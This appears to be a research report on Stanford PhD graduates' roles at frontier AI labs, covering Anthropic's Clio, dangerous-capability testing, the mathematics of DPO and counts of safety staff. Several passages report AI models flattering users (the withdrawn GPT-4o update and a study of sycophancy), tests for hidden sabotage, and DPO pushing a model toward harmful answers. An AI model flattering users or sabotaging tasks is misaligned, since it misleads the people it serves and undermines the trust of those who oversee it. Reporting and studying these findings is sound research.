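The team had worked on GPT-5.5, released shortly before the interview, and on earlier reasoning models. This is capabilities work, which none of the three definitions of a safety role covers. His background in evaluation is still relevant, because a team choosing between possible improvements needs a reliable way to tell which ones help. The interview also covers using models as judges, the idea behind AlpacaEval.

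It isn't clear whether Dubois finished his doctorate. His homepage describes him as a former PhD student of Liang and Hashimoto, but the Stanford NLP Group still listed him as a current student in September 2025, when he was already at OpenAI. He isn't counted for now. If he did finish, the wider total of doctoral graduates with evidence of a lab job would rise from 20 to 21.

HELM had 50 authors, and at least seven of them later joined frontier labs. Ananya Kumar, Drew Arad Hudson and Sang Michael Xie are among the 17 doctoral graduates in the main lab count. The other four are the former postdocs Durmus, Santurkar, Tsipras and Yuhuai Wu. Of the seven, only Durmus is listed in the rosters on a named safety or societal-impacts team.

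Santurkar and Tsipras were both interested in safety before they joined OpenAI. Santurkar writes in *Shibani Santurkar* that she wants to build machine learning tools that work reliably and to understand what happens when they fail. At Stanford she, Durmus and others studied whose opinions language models reflect. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, recommended a grant of $330,792 to Stanford for Tsipras's work on adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them.

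Dimitris Tsipras's publication list in a computer science database includes the 2024 *OpenAI o1 System Card*. A system card is a report that a lab publishes with a new model, usually describing its safety tests. It can list people who built the model as well as those who tested it, so his name on it doesn't show that he worked on a safety team.

### Clio and Anthropic's Societal Impacts team

Tamkin, Durmus and Ganguli have all worked on Clio, Anthropic's system for finding out how people use Claude without staff reading their chats. Ganguli was the founding research director of Stanford's HAI before he started Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, which he still leads. His doctorate, in computational neuroscience, is from New York University, so he is not an example of a Stanford doctorate leading to a lab.

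In *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, Tamkin (2024) said he was on the team and that its subjects included discrimination, persuasion, elections and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. That puts him under the middle definition of a safety role. He names no team on his more recent pages. A December 2025 copy of his homepage, *Alex Tamkin*, lists Clio and research on AI and the economy, but also Claude Artifacts, a product feature.

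Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how the system works:

1. A model notes a few facts about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts these descriptions into lists of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar numbers, and sorts them into clusters.
3. A model looks at examples from each cluster and writes a title and a summary.
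4. Clio arranges thousands of small clusters under broader headings. Requests for help with a dark comedy, for instance, come under writing assistance.
5. Staff explore the results on a map, which they can colour by features such as how often Claude refused.

Clio discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations. A model then reads the remaining summaries and removes those that contain private information. The definition of "private" is broad and includes details that identify a business with 15 employees. Clio has no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because the summaries are ordinary text and there is no simple way to calculate how much they reveal.

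They tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated on known topics in several languages. It assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier, so 94% may be optimistic. In a separate audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final clusters contained private data. That result depends on nobody trying to defeat the protections. Outside researchers have since examined that possibility in *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which covers ways to extract private information from the summaries of systems like Clio.

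Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. The Clio study covered a million conversations from the free and individual paid versions of Claude. Web and mobile app development was the largest category, at more than 10% of conversations. Writing, research and education each made up between 6% and 10%. Smaller clusters included interpreting dreams and running games of Dungeons & Dragons. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to be about elder care.

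Later research used the same kind of data to study work. According to a summary of a talk Tamkin gave at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab in May 2025, about 36% of occupations used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks. In 57% of usage, people seemed to work with the model, for example by learning from it or improving a draft, and in the other 43% they handed over the task. These figures cover only one company's product.

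Anthropic also uses Clio for safety investigations, with weaker privacy protections. Staff keep the small clusters, skip the final privacy check and can trace results to individual accounts. A small group of authorised employees may read conversations that appear to break the rules. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed them.

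The authors also looked for errors in Anthropic's automatic safety filters. They had a model rate how concerning conversations were on a scale from 1 to 5, and compared each cluster's average rating with how often the filters had flagged it. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where the measures disagreed, the authors found that the filters had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and players discussing the fighting strength of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The filters also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This comparison treats the model's ratings as correct, so some of the apparent filter errors could be mistakes in the ratings.

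*It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, a press profile of the Societal Impacts team, reports that staff across Anthropic now use Clio, including to see how well reinforcement learning is working. Clio therefore helps to improve the product as well as to catch abuse and inform the public.

Clio's biggest weakness as a safety tool is that it looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is unlikely to reveal one person making a single, very dangerous request. It also can't show what a skilled attacker could make a model do, so a lab needs other tests before release.

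### Dangerous-capability tests

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to track capabilities that could cause severe harm. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company was looking for someone to lead this work, with duties that included describing possible threats, running capability tests and setting risk thresholds. The job was in Safety Systems, whose work, according to OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety*, includes decisions about whether and how to release models. At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team is mainly responsible for this testing.

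Experience with benchmarks is useful in testing for dangerous capabilities, but the aims are different. HELM gave every model the same simple prompts to make the comparison fair, and acknowledged that more sophisticated prompting would have produced better results. Testers looking for dangerous capabilities have to seek out those better results, because an attacker would. They are also less interested in averages. A model that gives a workable plan for a cyberattack once in 50 attempts would do badly on an ordinary benchmark, but it could still be dangerous. HELM also published all its prompts and the models' answers, which these testers can't safely do.

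None of the rosters or personal pages lists a doctoral graduate of these groups on a dangerous-capability team. Bowman comes closest because his report on OpenAI's models included tests of hidden sabotage, but he leads an alignment group.

Akshay Jagadeesh, a researcher at OpenAI with a Stanford doctorate, is another possible match. His MATS profile, *Akshay Jagadeesh*, lists his focus as "Capability and Propensity Evaluations", meaning tests of what models can do and tend to do, along with training methods for alignment. But his background is in neuroscience, and the profile doesn't connect him with any of the advisers studied here.

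Santurkar also has an indirect connection to OpenAI's Preparedness team through her doctoral adviser at MIT, Aleksander Mądry, who set up the team, according to Palazzolo in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. She may have joined the company because of him, or worked on his team, but there is no evidence of either.

Changes inside the labs make evaluation jobs harder to trace. The Next Web reported in 2026 that OpenAI was moving its safety work closer to model development, and that its head of safety systems was leaving. Someone who tests for dangerous capabilities could now have a general research title.

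The absence of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that there are none. A better test would be to search the labs' system cards and papers from 2025 and 2026 for the 129 graduates' names and check what each person contributed.

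## Who went into capabilities and product work, and does preference training count as alignment?

Three of the 17 doctoral graduates in the main lab count clearly do capabilities work: Ananya Kumar at Meta, Rohan Taori at Anthropic and Sang Michael Xie at OpenAI. Eric Mitchell and Yu Bai at OpenAI and Archit Sharma at Google DeepMind are harder to place because no public list names their teams. Mitchell and Sharma helped invent Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method of preference training. Researchers disagree about whether preference training is alignment work or product development.

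| Person | Tie to Stanford | Latest known employer | Work there | In the lab count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ananya Kumar | Doctorate under Liang and Ma | Meta's superintelligence group | New foundation models | Yes |
| Rohan Taori | Doctorate | Anthropic | Multimodal pretraining | Yes |
| Sang Michael Xie | Doctorate under Liang and Ma | OpenAI | Synthetic data and reinforcement learning | Yes |
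| Eric Mitchell | Doctorate under Manning and Finn | OpenAI | Team unknown | Yes |
| Yu Bai | Doctorate under Duchi | OpenAI | Team unknown | Yes |
| Archit Sharma | Doctorate under Finn | Google DeepMind | Team unknown | Yes |
| Rafael Rafailov | Doctorate under Finn | Thinking Machines | Team unknown | No, not one of the five labs |
| Shengjia Zhao | Doctorate, adviser unconfirmed | Meta's superintelligence group | Chief scientist | No |
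| Hongyu Ren | Doctorate, adviser unconfirmed | Meta's superintelligence group | Researcher | No |

### From OpenAI to Meta

By his own account, Kumar was a core contributor to the reinforcement learning algorithms behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. He co-led research on GPT-4.1 and also worked on o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On GPT-4.5 he worked on evaluation during pretraining, which the broad definition of a safety role would cover. But the count goes by present jobs, and none of the three definitions covers his. He is now a research lead at TBD Lab, which Observer's *Ruoming Pang, Meta’s $200M Superintelligence Hire, Jumps to OpenAI* (2026) describes as a small, secretive unit that builds Meta's next generation of foundation models.

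His background could have led him to a safety team. The Org says he worked on machine learning safety, among other subjects, as an engineer at DeepMind before his doctorate. At Stanford he studied why models fail on data unlike their training data, a problem that matters for both safety and products.

Zhao and Ren made the same move a few months before Kumar. Gurman and Wagner reported in June 2025 that Meta had hired both, in *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team* (2025). Zhao joined OpenAI in 2022. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT and reasoning model expert becomes Chief Scientist at Meta’s Superintelligence Labs*, he helped build the first training pipeline for ChatGPT, the main training methods for GPT-4 and the "o" series of reasoning models. Ren led post-training for GPT-4o, o1-mini, o3 and o4-mini, according to Tech Buzz China's *REN Hongyu (任泓宇)* (2026),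 which still listed him at Meta in June 2026.

A month after hiring Zhao, Meta made him chief scientist of its superintelligence group (Wagner, 2025, *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*). In a post quoted in VentureBeat's *Meta announces its Superintelligence Labs Chief Scientist*, Zhao wrote that he looked forward to building artificial superintelligence "and aligning it to empower people". A chief scientist is responsible for the whole research programme, so this statement doesn't make the job a safety role.

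Zhao and Ren both have Stanford doctorates, but neither NDTV's *From OpenAI To Meta*, which covers Zhao, nor Ren's profile names an adviser. Zhao often published with Ermon as a student, so Ermon probably advised him. If that is confirmed, the wider total of doctoral graduates with evidence of a lab job would rise from 20 to 21. Ren published mostly with Jure Leskovec, who runs none of the groups studied here.

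### Graduates at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

On its podcast page *Building the next generation of AI models*, the investment firm Foundation Capital describes Taori as a researcher on Anthropic's multimodal pretraining team. Multimodal models work with images or sound as well as text. The page is undated, so he may have changed teams since, but it is the best evidence of his role, and by its description he falls outside all three definitions.

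Xie is an even clearer case, listing two research interests, "using AI for AI" and "new capabilities". The first includes systems that improve themselves or generate their own training data, and the second includes agents and models with memory.

There is much less information about Bai. Duchi lists Bai's 2019 statistics doctorate and gives his job as "Researcher, OpenAI", which doesn't indicate what he works on there.

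Mitchell's team at OpenAI is also unknown, as IRIS Lab lists him only as a research scientist there. According to his student profile, Knight-Hennessy Scholars' *Eric Mitchell*, he is committed to the responsible development of AI and worked on the safe control of household robots at Samsung. This is evidence of what he cared about before he joined OpenAI.

His publications show a continuing interest in preference training. ML Anthology's *Mitchell, Eric* lists a 2026 paper with Sharma, Finn and others on adapting a model to an individual user from a few examples of their preferences. It also lists a 2024 paper, with Sharma as first author, that questioned the value of using AI judgments in training. Sharma and his co-authors found that much of the apparent benefit came from using a weak teacher in the first stage of training and a stronger judge in the second.

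Rafailov is at Thinking Machines, whose early staff included OpenAI's former heads of post-training and safety research. According to Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab*, the company's first stated priorities were helping people adapt AI to their needs, laying foundations for more capable models, and practicing open science. Preference training could fall under either of the first two.

The count excludes Yuhuai Wu because the Stanford NLP Group lists him as a former postdoc. He contributed very directly to capabilities as a co-founder of xAI.

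### Alpaca

Before DPO, Taori and other Stanford students showed that an earlier stage of post-training could be done for less than $600. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's LLaMA 7B on 52,000 instructions, each with an example answer. They generated these examples with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 instead of paying people to write them.

In a preliminary test on single requests, Alpaca behaved much like text-davinci-003. Foundation Capital says on its page that the project reached "ChatGPT-level performance", a stronger claim than Alpaca's authors made.

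The release was limited to academic research because LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use, OpenAI's terms prohibited using its output to develop competing models, and the team had not designed adequate safety measures (Stanford CRFM, 2023). The team later took down the public demo, partly because of hosting costs.

Some people who worried about AI risk saw the low cost as bad news. In *Alpaca*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter feared that data written by models would gradually replace data written by people and "drift away from humanity". The thread also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who thought people underestimated how much it mattered that one company's model could be trained so cheaply on another's answers.

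As a student, Rohan Taori researched how to understand and improve machine learning systems in real use, according to an interview he gave The Sequence at the time, *Rohan Taori on Stanford's Alpaca, Alpaca Farm and the Future of LLMs*. Alpaca and his later job at Anthropic both fit that description.

Alpaca learned by imitation, from training data that contained one answer to each instruction. Preference training adds comparisons that show which acceptable answers are better than others.

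### How DPO works

The usual method of preference training in early 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers trained a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that the scores predicted which of two answers people would prefer. They then used a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), to train the language model to write answers with high scores. This stage took a lot of computation and was often unstable, partly because the language model had to keep writing new answers during training.

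Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on the pairs directly. Their derivation starts from the goal of RLHF:

maximise: average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the question, y is an answer and r is the reward. π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model, a copy of the model from before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new model's own answers, so it grows as the model moves away from the reference. β sets how strongly training penalizes this movement. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates because its training data included nothing like them.

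**The best policy.** A policy is a rule for choosing answers, in this case the model's probabilities. The one that best meets the goal is:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

The normaliser Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) over all possible answers. The goal for one question equals β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Training can't change the first term, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* gives the highest total.

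Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two answers, with rewards of 1 and 0. If β is 1, the best policy gives the first answer 73% of the time. Lowering β to 0.5 weakens the penalty for departing from the reference model, and the figure rises to 88%.

**The reward as a log-ratio.** Developers can't use the formula directly, because a language model has far too many possible answers to add up Z(x). But they can rearrange it:

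r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The reward is now the logarithm of the ratio between the best policy's probability of giving the answer and the reference policy's, plus a term that depends only on the question.

**The cancelled normaliser.** RLHF commonly uses the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer depends on the difference between the two rewards:

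chance of preferring y₁ to y₂ = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which AlpacaEval's length correction also uses. Both answers respond to the same question, so both rewards contain the same term, β log Z(x), and subtracting one reward from the other removes it.

**The loss.** What remains contains only probabilities that the developer can calculate. If y_w is the answer that people preferred and y_l is the other one, training minimises:

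loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) ÷ π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) ÷ π_ref(y_l|x)))

The developer needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. The paper also proves that a reward written as a log-ratio can represent every pattern of preferences that the Bradley–Terry model allows. Dropping Z(x) loses nothing important, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a question changes neither people's predicted choices nor the best policy.

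The proof applies to an ideal solution and assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices and that the trained model can represent the best policy exactly. With limited data and a real network, DPO and RLHF can produce different models.

### A worked example

Take β = 0.1, the authors' default. Suppose the preferred answer has a log-ratio of +2, which means that the model is now about 7.4 times as likely to give it as the reference was. The rejected answer has a log-ratio of −1, so it is about 0.37 times as likely as before. The calculation is:

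1. Subtract the log-ratios and multiply by β: 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3.
2. Apply the logistic function: σ(0.3) ≈ 0.574. The model's implicit rewards predict the person's choice with 57% confidence.
3. Take the negative logarithm: −log(0.574) ≈ 0.55.

The table compares this result with three other cases. The weight affects the size of the next adjustment, which makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

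| Log-ratio, preferred answer | Log-ratio, rejected answer | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −1 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| −1 | +2 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| −1 | −4 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

The third row has the answers in the wrong order, so it gets the largest weight. In the paper's experiments, a simpler method without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

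The last row shows a weakness of the loss, which is as low as in the second row even though the preferred answer has become less likely than before training. The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios, so probability can move from both answers to a third that nobody has judged.

Danqi Chen, the Stanford graduate now at Princeton, tested the consequences with Razin, Malladi and other colleagues in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2025). When they used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability had moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. The problem was worst when the model represented the two answers in a pair very similarly, so choosing pairs with more distinct answers helped.

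### The 2023 experiments

The first DPO experiments used models that are tiny by present standards, none with more than 6 billion parameters.

In the simplest experiment, GPT-2-large was trained to complete film reviews in a positive tone, and a classifier supplied the true reward. Across 22 training runs with DPO and other methods, DPO earned the most reward for a given distance from the reference model. It even beat a version of PPO with access to the true reward.

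The second task was to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones, and chose DPO's about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. When human judges compared DPO with PPO directly, they chose DPO 58% of the time, a modest lead given that they agreed with one another on only 65% of the DPO comparisons. The gap was larger on news articles, which neither model had trained on. There, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over the reference ones 36% of the time, and PPO's 26%.

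The third test used 170,000 conversations from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless assistants. DPO improved on the preferred answers in the data and did about as well as generating 128 answers and keeping the one with the highest score, which is far too slow for everyday use. The researchers could not get a public PPO model to beat the base model, so they used the 128-answer method as a rough substitute for PPO in the comparison.

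The results were good evidence that DPO could match RLHF with much less effort, at least in small models, but they could not show that it would do so in large ones. Performance in the dialogue test also dropped slightly towards the end of training, so the paper left open whether long training would teach the model to exploit flaws in the preference data.

According to the DPO paper's statement of contributions, Rafailov derived the loss and proved the theoretical results. Sharma started the discussion of alternatives to PPO and led the training for the film review and summary experiments. Mitchell wrote the first working version, trained the large models for summaries and dialogue, and ran the human study. His reference code is still public on GitHub under *eric-mitchell*. Ermon, Manning and Finn supervised the work, so DPO came from three of the groups in this study.

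### How developers use DPO now

DPO took several months to catch on. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that many groups outside the big labs were struggling to reproduce RLHF when the DPO paper came out in May 2023. It took them until about the autumn to find the right data and settings. Two open models released that autumn, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, then showed that the method worked, and many researchers spent 2024 developing variants. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training as DPO's main advantages.

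DPO is now one of several standard tools. Tülu 3, a later open model, was trained with DPO after supervised training. For each prompt, its developers had several models write answers and GPT-4o judge them, then trained Tülu on pairs of better and worse answers. Stanford's deep reinforcement learning course, CS224R (2026), still teaches DPO and RLHF together as the second stage of post-training, after training on instructions.

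Frontier labs have moved on to other questions. Latent Space's *From GPT-4.1 to 5.1* (2025), an interview with Josh McGrath of OpenAI, treats the choice between PPO and DPO as a debate from 2023. The newer approach is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which software checks the model's output, for instance by testing whether a program works. McGrath is mainly concerned with data quality and how far developers can trust the reward. The labs rarely publish their full training recipes, so it is hard to know how much they use DPO in their latest models.

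### The case for calling it alignment

Preference training grew out of alignment research. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking people which of two short clips looked more like one. They wanted a way to give a machine a goal that people can recognise but can't easily write down, a problem alignment researchers still face.

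The Stanford paper on DPO has a similar aim. It describes choosing a model's desired behaviour from everything it has learned as crucial to making AI "safe, performant, and controllable". Many teachers also classify DPO as alignment. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls it an "alignment method", and an AI safety course at UC San Diego in autumn 2025 listed it among four popular ways to align models.

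People who design the comparisons for preference training decide, case by case, what the model should do when helpfulness and safety conflict, so it would be odd to exclude them from a count of alignment researchers.

More recent tests support only part of this argument. The models that Anthropic and OpenAI exchanged in 2025 were useful assistants and had all gone through extensive post-training. Yet each misbehaved in some of the tests, so learning to give answers that people prefer in ordinary conversations evidently did not determine how the models would act under pressure.

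Preference training also faces the problem of scalable oversight, because people can only give useful preferences if they can tell which answer is better.

### The case against

Preference training also made chatbots successful products. Customers value a model more when it follows instructions, stays on topic and writes in a pleasant tone. Zhao and Ren worked on post-training for ChatGPT's models, and Meta then hired them to help build superintelligence, which suggests their employers valued these skills for more than safety.

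DPO can make a model more capable in ways that have little to do with human intent, as a 2025 experiment shows. According to RLHF Book's *From research to practice*, researchers took a version of Tülu 3 that scored 76.0% on a test of school mathematics and had two weaker models write answers to the same prompts. Training Tülu to imitate the better model's answers lowered its score to 70.3%. Training it with DPO, with the better model's answers as preferred and the worse model's as rejected, raised its score to 81.5%. Tülu had learned from the difference between the two sets of answers, even though it could already do better than either model.

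The other main objection is that people often prefer answers that please them to answers that are true. The authors of DPO used a related example. If half of all people believe something false, a model should know about the misconception but shouldn't repeat it half the time. Yet the loss has no term for truth. Suppose 60% of judges prefer an answer containing the misconception, and the reference model gives the true and false answers equally often. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives the false answer about 98% of the time:

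false ÷ true = (0.6 ÷ 0.4)^(1 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 58

Although only a slight majority of the judges preferred the false answer, the model would give it almost every time. RLHF has the same optimal policy, so it has the same problem. A higher β weakens the effect, and at 0.5 the model would give the false answer 69% of the time. In practice, training usually stops well short of the optimal policy, but it still pushes the model toward the false answer.

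In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. The company had changed the training in several ways, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed these changes together had weakened the reward signal that limited flattery.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues, a Stanford-led team that included Jurafsky, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They were also more willing to use the model again and rated its answers as better, so a company that trained on those ratings would be teaching its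 model to flatter.

Defenders can fairly reply that developers may choose different judges. They could train on pairs in which the preferred answer politely corrects the user, which would reduce flattery. Work like Mitchell and Sharma's 2026 paper on personal preferences could also either reduce flattery or increase it. A model that learns what one user wants may serve that person's real intentions better, or it may just learn what that person likes to hear.

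Preference training uses the same mathematics whether the preferred answer is a refusal, a correct proof or a compliment. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore favours treating it as a general technique and classifying the people who use it by what they are trying to teach the model. Under that rule, building comparisons to make a model admit its mistakes is alignment work, and using DPO to raise mathematics scores is capabilities work.

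### Why job descriptions don't settle it

It is difficult to find out what a person at a lab is trying to teach a model. According to OpenAI's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training*, the team prepares models for ChatGPT and other products and makes sure that they are "safe, efficient, and reliable". A job there could involve any of the three. OpenAI's *Research Scientist, Science of Post Training* (2025) advertises a job on a team that advances RLHF to "drive progress in model alignment". The same page says that the wider group's models go into ChatGPT, so the word "alignment" is not enough to count the team as safety staff.

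Team names can change while the work stays much the same. OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* advertisement, from August 2026, has almost the same description as the post-training one but calls the team "Personal AGI". OpenAI's *Researcher, Artifacts* is for a group that trains the agents in the company's products. The group's work includes software tool use, a capability, and factuality, which many people would call a safety concern.

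The broad definition of a safety role includes preference training but not other post-training, such as Yann Dubois's work at OpenAI. Mitchell and Sharma may or may not qualify under it. Their best-known paper introduced DPO, a preference training method, but they wrote it as students, and their jobs at OpenAI and Google DeepMind may not involve preference training.

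## Is the share in safety roles low?

At least three of the 17 doctoral graduates at the frontier labs, or 18%, work in alignment, interpretability or safety evaluation. The teams of ten others are unknown, so the true share could be as high as 76%. Whether either figure is low depends on what share of comparable researchers at the labs do safety work, which no frontier lab publishes.

### The count by role

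The table classifies all 17 under the three definitions of a safety role. Most of the evidence dates from September 2025 to September 2026, but the page describing Rohan Taori's job is undated.

| Graduate | Lab | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Bowman | Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jesse Mu | Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhengxuan Wu | Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
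| Alex Tamkin | Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rohan Taori | Anthropic | No | No | No |
| Sang Michael Xie | OpenAI | No | No | No |
| Ananya Kumar | Meta | No | No | No |
| Yu Bai | OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Eric Mitchell | OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Drew Arad Hudson | Google DeepMind | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Urvashi Khandelwal | Google DeepMind | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
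| Annie Marsden | Google DeepMind | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Abi See | Google DeepMind | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Archit Sharma | Google DeepMind | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Yun-Hsuan Sung | Google DeepMind | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Annie Xie | Google DeepMind | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Allan Zhou | Google DeepMind | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Tamkin is the hardest known case to classify. He may have left the Societal Impacts team, but he is first author on the Clio paper, so he would still meet the middle definition for readers who count it as a safety paper.

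Counting all ten unknowns first as non-safety staff and then as safety staff gives a lower and an upper bound for each definition.

| Definition | Known safety roles | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 3 | 3 of 17 (18%) | 13 of 17 (76%) |
| Middle | 4 | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Broad | 4 | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |

The broad definition adds nobody, because there is no public evidence that any of the 17 now works on preference training or general evaluation. It could still add Mitchell and Sharma, who helped invent a method of preference training, once more is known about their current work.

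The upper bounds are very unlikely to be right, since all ten would have to work on safety. The lower bounds are more plausible, because safety jobs are easier to identify than others, but they could easily be a little too low. Wu's interpretability work at Google DeepMind is known only because he mentions it on his homepage, and each similar discovery would raise the share by six points.

Leaving out the unknowns and calculating the share from the other seven would be a mistake, because the figures, 43% in narrow safety roles and 57% in middle ones, are probably too high.

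Yining Chen, Khaled Saab and Yang Song are not on the six lists, and their current teams are also unknown. Adding them would widen the narrow range slightly, to between 15% and 80%.

### What six people can show

A smaller example shows the uncertainty more clearly. In September 2025 the Stanford NLP Group listed five former doctoral students at OpenAI and Anthropic: Kumar, Mitchell, Mu, Taori and Tamkin. Adding Bowman, whom it listed at New York University, brings the total to six. Two of the six (33%), Bowman and Mu, are in narrow safety roles.

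Reclassifying one person moves that share by 17 points. It would be 50% if Mitchell turned out to work on alignment, and 17% if Mu had left the alignment team since the roster came out. Kumar has since left OpenAI and Sang Michael Xie has joined it, so the total is still six.

A 95% binomial interval for two out of six runs from about 4% to 78%. To calculate it, a statistician imagines that each graduate independently has the same chance, p, of ending up in a safety role, and asks which values of p fit the result reasonably well:

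- At p = 4%, two or more of the six would be in safety roles only about 2.5% of the time.
- At p = 78%, two or fewer would be in safety roles only about 2.5% of the time.

Values of p between these limits are harder to rule out. If p were 20%, a group of six would include two or more safety researchers 34% of the time. If p were 50%, it would include two or fewer 34% of the time. Six people are therefore too few to tell whether a fifth or half of lab-bound graduates go into safety.

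Opinion polls use similar intervals because pollsters question only a sample of voters. But if the six graduates are everyone on the roster who was at those two companies, and their jobs are correctly classified, then exactly a third were in safety roles, with no sampling error.

The interval is still useful for judging whether the result reflects a lasting tendency. Mu might have taken a job on another team if the alignment team had been full that year. Anyone predicting where the next six graduates will go, or generalizing about their training, has to allow for such accidents.

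The interval is probably too narrow for this purpose. It assumes that the graduates chose jobs independently, but people who share an adviser often hear about the same jobs and may recruit one another. It also doesn't account for wrong job titles or graduates missing from the roster.

### Adding Google DeepMind and Meta

The share falls when the count includes the other labs, but the range gets wider.

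| People included | Number | Narrow safety roles | Share if unknowns are non-safety | Share if unknowns are safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP roster, OpenAI and Anthropic | 6 | 2 | 33% | 50% |
| NLP roster, with Google DeepMind and Meta's superintelligence group | 11 | 2 | 18% | 64% |
| All six lists | 17 | 3 | 18% | 76% |
| All six lists, plus Google and Meta staff in unclear units | 35 | 3 | 9% | 89% |

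Including Google DeepMind lowers the share from 33% to 18%, but it mostly adds people whose work is unknown. Only one of its nine graduates can be classified, compared with all four at Anthropic. The Stanford IRIS Lab, for example, lists Annie Xie, Zhou and Sharma only as research scientists at Google DeepMind. The drop therefore doesn't show that graduates at the company are less interested in safety.

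The last row includes 18 people who may not work at a frontier lab. The NLP roster lists one of them, Jenny Hong, as a research scientist in "Responsible AI at Meta". That could count as a safety role under the middle definition, but only if her team belonged to Meta's superintelligence group, which the roster doesn't specify.

The narrow share for all 17 is 18%, with a binomial interval of about 4% to 43%. This calculation counts the ten unknowns as non-safety staff, so the real uncertainty is greater.

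### How many people at the labs work on safety?

Whether 18% is low depends on what share of all comparable researchers at the labs work on safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, made the most direct attempt to find this out in the company survey for its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026. The survey asked each company for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each of its safety teams, counting each person once. Its examples of safety research included scalable oversight, interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities, so the answers would have fitted the narrow definition well.

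None of the five frontier labs gave a number in the survey. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams, no answer appears for Google DeepMind, and xAI didn't return the survey. Only Z.ai, a Chinese company outside the five, gave a figure, answering "10+".

The best available estimate is that about 3.4% of the combined workforce of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI does safety work. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, reported the count behind it in March 2026 in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. The labs had refused to give her staffing figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to estimate them. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. According to Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, it found 373 people doing safety work out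 of an estimated workforce of more than 11,000.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Glass.ai used a wide definition of safety that included security and protecting users' mental health. It also counted fellows on temporary contracts and people in bug bounty programmes, which pay for reports of security flaws and are often open to outsiders. But it would have missed staff who publish little about their jobs, and it did not cover Meta.

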